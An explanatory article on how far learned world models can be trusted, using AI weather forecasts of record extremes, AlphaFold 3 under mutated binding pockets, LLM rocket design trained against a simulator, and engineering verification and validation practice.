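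| System | Task | Learned from data | Laws built in | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, WeatherNext 2 | forecast the weather | how the whole atmosphere changes | none | later measurements |
| NeuralGCM | forecast weather, simulate climate | rain, clouds and other small-scale processes | equations of air flow, water budget | later measurements |
| AlphaFold 3 | place a molecule in a protein | structures of known complexes | almost none | laboratory structures, where they exist |
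| Rocket-designing language models | propose a design | text, then simulated flights | none | flight simulator |

### Weather on ordinary days

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, takes the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and then uses its own prediction as input for the next step. It is a world model that takes no actions as input. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model.

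*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast and two similar networks, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It measures accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Over land in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the number of days ahead). All three networks predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times.

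Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts from which users can read probabilities. Researchers score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of forecasts with the outcome. Lower scores are better. If an ensemble gives 28 and 32 degrees equal chances and the temperature is 30, the CRPS is 1 degree. A single forecast of 28 would score 2 degrees.

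Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared forecasts for land in 2022 from two learned ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For temperature three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) 25% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen, an operational version of Google's GenCast, had one 17% lower.

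Some of this advantage may come from correcting local biases. Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical formula, fitted for each grid cell to the ensemble's past forecasts, which lowered its CRPS by 14%. WeatherNext 2 was still about 13% better than the adjusted version.

So the good results on ordinary days come from a learned world model, but that model still depends on physics-based software, which helped produce the training data and prepares the starting state for most learned forecasts. The first models that forecast directly from observations are only now appearing.

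### Molecules in altered binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the previous best model. When researchers supplied the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program.

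Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested what such models do when the pocket changes. They started with the protein CDK2 and ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the pocket help to hold it. They replaced all the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) that touch ATP in three ways:

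- with glycine, the smallest, which removes the side groups that hold ATP
- with phenylalanine, a bulky one that should fill the pocket
- with amino acids whose properties differ from the originals

AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, still put ATP in the pocket after the first change. After the change to phenylalanine, some models moved it partly out, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. After the third change, the models again left ATP in the original site.

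The models' training data included CDK2 bound to ATP, so they could have been reproducing a memorized structure. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test with MEK1 bound to an inhibitor that was not in the training data. Three of the four models again placed the inhibitor in nearly the same position however the researchers changed the pocket. CDK2 and MEK1 belong to the same large family of proteins, so the models could still have relied on the resemblance between them.

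They then altered the pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. The model's confidence scores did little to identify the errors. Among predictions with confidence scores above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original position, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

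Masters and colleagues inferred from chemistry that these pockets would no longer bind ATP, but did not measure it. The inference is weakest for the changes to glycine, because ATP also attaches to the protein's backbone, which those changes leave in place. It is much stronger for the changes to phenylalanine, whose atoms would occupy the space ATP needs.

The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers capped the groups that attach a sugar to its protein, one after another, Chai-1 moved the sugar out at the first cap, AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to react. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* extends the concern to the shapes of proteins themselves and also reports failures in the models' confidence scores.

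A co-folding model can therefore be very useful for placing a familiar kind of drug in an ordinary protein, but it is much less reliable for predicting whether a mutation makes the protein resistant to the drug. The model's reliance on resemblance to its training examples explains both results. A simple separate program could catch some of the errors by rejecting any prediction in which atoms overlap, but it would miss the glycine predictions, which had no obvious overlaps. Catching those would require calculating or measuring how strongly the molecule binds.

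### Rockets designed with a simulator

A simulator can score a model's attempts at a new design, which has no known answer to check against. In *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025), language models designed model rockets by choosing the motor, the shape and materials of the body and fins, the parachutes and the launch angle. The simulator RocketPy then computed each rocket's flight. One task was to reach a target altitude, and the other was to land near a point 5.65 kilometres away. The scores also accounted for cost, structural failure and impact speed.

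For comparison, one person with several years of experience in student rocketry did the same tasks with the same interface.

| Score before reinforcement learning | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, average of single designs | 62.1 | 31.2 |
| Best model, best of ten designs | 69.7 | 60.1 |
| Best model, revising after each simulation | 75.7 | 71.8 |
| Human, first design | 44.3 | 46 |
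| Human, best design | 76.6 | 91.6 |

The models' first altitude designs generally beat the human's, but the human learned more from each simulation and had overtaken them by the fifth round. The best model came close to the human after 30 rounds, but on the landing task it stayed almost 20 points behind. Feedback still helped the models, since revising produced better designs than taking the best of ten separate attempts.

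Simonds then used the simulator's score as the reward in reinforcement learning for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Simonds reports that the trained model outperformed both the larger models and the human, and landed within 12 metres of the target. A 12-metre miss loses only 0.2% of the points for landing accuracy. The improvement came from the outside check, because the simulator's scores were the only new information in the training.

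These scores all come from simulated rockets, and real landings would probably be less precise. In documented test flights, RocketPy predicted the peak altitude to within 2%, which is good but still allows an error of 61 metres on a 10,000-foot flight. Wind matters even more for landing. If a rocket descends by parachute for 100 seconds, a wind 1 metre per second stronger than expected carries it 100 metres further. A developer could make the designs more robust by varying the wind and the motor's thrust between simulations and rewarding designs that do well across the whole range.

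The simulator also did not rule out impossible designs on its own, so after early tests Simonds added rules requiring the body to be wider and longer than the motor inside it.

### Record-breaking weather

Rare and dangerous conditions are harder to learn from data because the data contain few of them. Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures and winds in each land grid cell in 2020 with the records for the same month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring cells in the same event.

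On these cases, the physics-based HRES had a lower RMSE than all the learned models at nearly every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin between the new record and the old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem extrapolating, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

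Other researchers disputed this conclusion in October 2026. One difficulty is that Zhang's RMSE on records covers only days when a record occurred. Suppose the heat record is 40 degrees, and that under certain conditions the temperature reaches 41 on 20 days out of 100 and 36 on the other 80. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 37 every day, which is 4 degrees too low on every record day. Forecasting 41 every day would produce no error on record days but 80 false alarms.

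GraphCast and similar networks learn to forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that comparing the two on record-breaking weather mistakes a difference in the type of forecast for a difference in quality.

But averaging can't be the whole explanation. A forecast that picked 41 or 36 at random, with the correct probabilities, would be 5 degrees off on four record days out of five. Its RMSE over all record days would be about 4.5 degrees, worse than the averaged forecast's 4 degrees. HRES can do better on records only if it forecasts them too often, it contains information that the learned models lack, or the learned models fall short of the best possible average.

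Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, provide evidence on the first possibility. Zhang, who led the earlier study, is a co-author. They counted correct forecasts, misses and false alarms for records in 2022, and added Microsoft's Aurora to the comparison. Per 100 heat records that occurred, their figures come to the following:

| Model | Correctly forecast | Missed | False alarms |
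|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. With these counts, HRES is the best of the three models if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is the best if it does less. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records, so overforecasting doesn't explain its lower errors there. Its finer grid may help, and so may the reference data, which come from the same modelling system.

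In the earlier study, Zhang's group had anticipated the problem of false alarms. They shifted the forecasts up and down to trade misses against false alarms, and found that HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings. The ranking was nearly the same for moderate extremes and records.

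The growing errors aren't clear evidence of a cap either. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average underestimates days selected because they turned out extreme. A forecast of 37 degrees is 4 degrees too low on days that reach 41 and 6 too low on days that reach 43.

### Forecasting the chance of a record

An ensemble can assign a 20% chance to a record. The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are by averaging (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, forecasting 20% every day gives a score of 0.16, while ruling out a record every day gives 0.2 and announcing one every day gives 0.8.

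Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records three days ahead was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherGen's was 21% lower, and the statistically adjusted physics-based ensemble's was 14% lower. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London in July 2022, for example, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too cool twelve hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

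These results depend on which dataset is treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

They therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On this comparison, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This is more direct evidence in favour of the learned models, though about half of the station records exceeded every forecast in their ensembles. Some of those misses are hard to avoid, because a grid cell covers many square kilometres and a station measures one spot.

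Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on a coarser grid, also for 2022. With ERA5 as the reference, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed. GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast, did 29% worse on wind records two days ahead.

In forecasts of record heat two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved a version of the CRPS that counts only the range above the old record by 21%. About 99% of this gain came from cases in which no record occurred, so the model was mostly better at avoiding false alarms. For the heat records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Fewer false alarms help emergency planners, but a headline about better forecasts of record heat might lead them to expect better forecasts of the records that do occur.

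These studies show that learned models can forecast weather beyond local records, but not that they can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London is ordinary in southern Spain, and the models learned from data on both places. Van Velthoven's data also had only 28 cases at the most extreme heat threshold, and some of those may belong to the same heatwave.

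### What a hybrid changes

Zhang and colleagues suggest hybrid models as one way to improve extrapolation. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) introduced the best-known example, Google's NeuralGCM. It solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. The networks work on one vertical column of air at a time.

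Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, trained a version directly on satellite measurements of rain. They built in a water budget for each column:

change in water = inflow + evaporation − rain

A network predicts the rain, and the program calculates the evaporation from the water budget. Suppose a column gains 1 millimetre of water from its neighbours and its total water falls by 3 millimetres. If the network predicts 6 millimetres of rain, evaporation must be 2. If it wrongly predicts 8, evaporation comes out as 4, and the budget still balances even though both numbers are wrong. Their accuracy therefore has to come from the satellite data.

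For 2020, a year not in its training data, this model's daily rain forecasts had a better CRPS than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all 15 forecast days. In 20-year simulations, its average rainfall had a mean absolute error of 0.45 millimetres per day, compared with 0.74 for 37 conventional climate simulations. It also did better against a second rainfall dataset that the researchers hadn't used in training. However, it underestimated the most extreme rain and forecast other variables less well than ECMWF's ensemble, as one would expect with grid cells about 300 kilometres wide.

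A warmer climate is a harder test of the built-in equations. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) raised the sea surface temperature in NeuralGCM by up to 4 degrees. Natural year-to-year variation rarely exceeds 2 degrees in most regions, so the largest increases were outside the range of the model's training data. NeuralGCM's global changes in temperature and rainfall resembled those of conventional climate models, but its upper atmosphere warmed differently and its stratospheric winds responded differently.

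The built-in equations probably explain much of the agreement in the lower atmosphere, though Chen and colleagues didn't run a version without them. There are no measurements of a world four degrees warmer to check these runs against, so the best available reference is conventional models, which also contain approximations that could be wrong.

### How engineers come to trust a model

Engineers who use a conventional simulator first check that it solves its equations correctly, a step they call verification. A typical program divides the bracket into small blocks and computes the stress in each. Suppose it gives 84 megapascals for the 20 mm bracket, then 88.5 with blocks half the size, and 89.6 with the blocks halved again. The answers are approaching the 90 megapascals that the formula gives, and the error shrinks by a factor of about four each time. If the answers varied erratically instead,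 the engineer would look for a mistake in the program or the set-up.

The next step is validation, which compares the model's answers with measurements that were not used to build it. This can reveal errors that verification can't, such as a wrong yield limit for the steel. Finally, the engineer states the range within which the comparison supports the model, for example steel plates from 10 to 40 mm thick under loads from 1 to 10 kilonewtons.

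A learned simulator makes the first step harder because it has no blocks to refine. Engineers can instead test a surrogate model on new cases against the slower simulator it replaces, or check a property that any correct answer must have, as the closed-loop test does for models of atomic forces. In a hybrid such as NeuralGCM, engineers can verify the flow equations in the usual way, but not the networks.

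Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) focuses on the other two steps. It draws on a brief by HAI, Stanford's AI institute, which warns that a faulty world model can be "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong". If developers train and test a robot in the same faulty environment, the error affects both the robot and the evidence that it is safe. Stanford Law School therefore recommends validating a learned environment for each intended use before anyone relies on it, and independently testing whether the results transfer to the real world.

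Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* calls for tests on rare but consequential cases, as well as average performance, and for renewed validation whenever the model, the hardware or the surroundings change materially. The evidence on weather and molecules fits these recommendations. Validation on average days would support using GraphCast to forecast tomorrow's temperature, but would be little evidence that it works in a warning system for record heat. Similarly, a test on intact binding sites doesn't validate AlphaFold 3 for mutated ones.

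A surrogate model's range of validity is easy to overstate. Suppose a surrogate was trained on plates of 10 to 40 mm and loads of 1 to 10 kilonewtons, but heavy loads appeared only with thick plates. A 12 mm plate under 9 kilonewtons is within both ranges, yet the training data contain nothing like it. A program that checks each quantity separately would accept this case, while one that measures the distance to the nearest training examples could send it to the slower simulator.

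A robot in motion may not have time for that, so it needs a safe response, such as slowing down, stopping or switching to a simpler controller. Stanford Law School adds that a separate safety system helps only if its evidence is independent. If the robot's planner and its safety system share a single camera and a pallet blocks it, the safety system may approve a path through whatever is behind the pallet.
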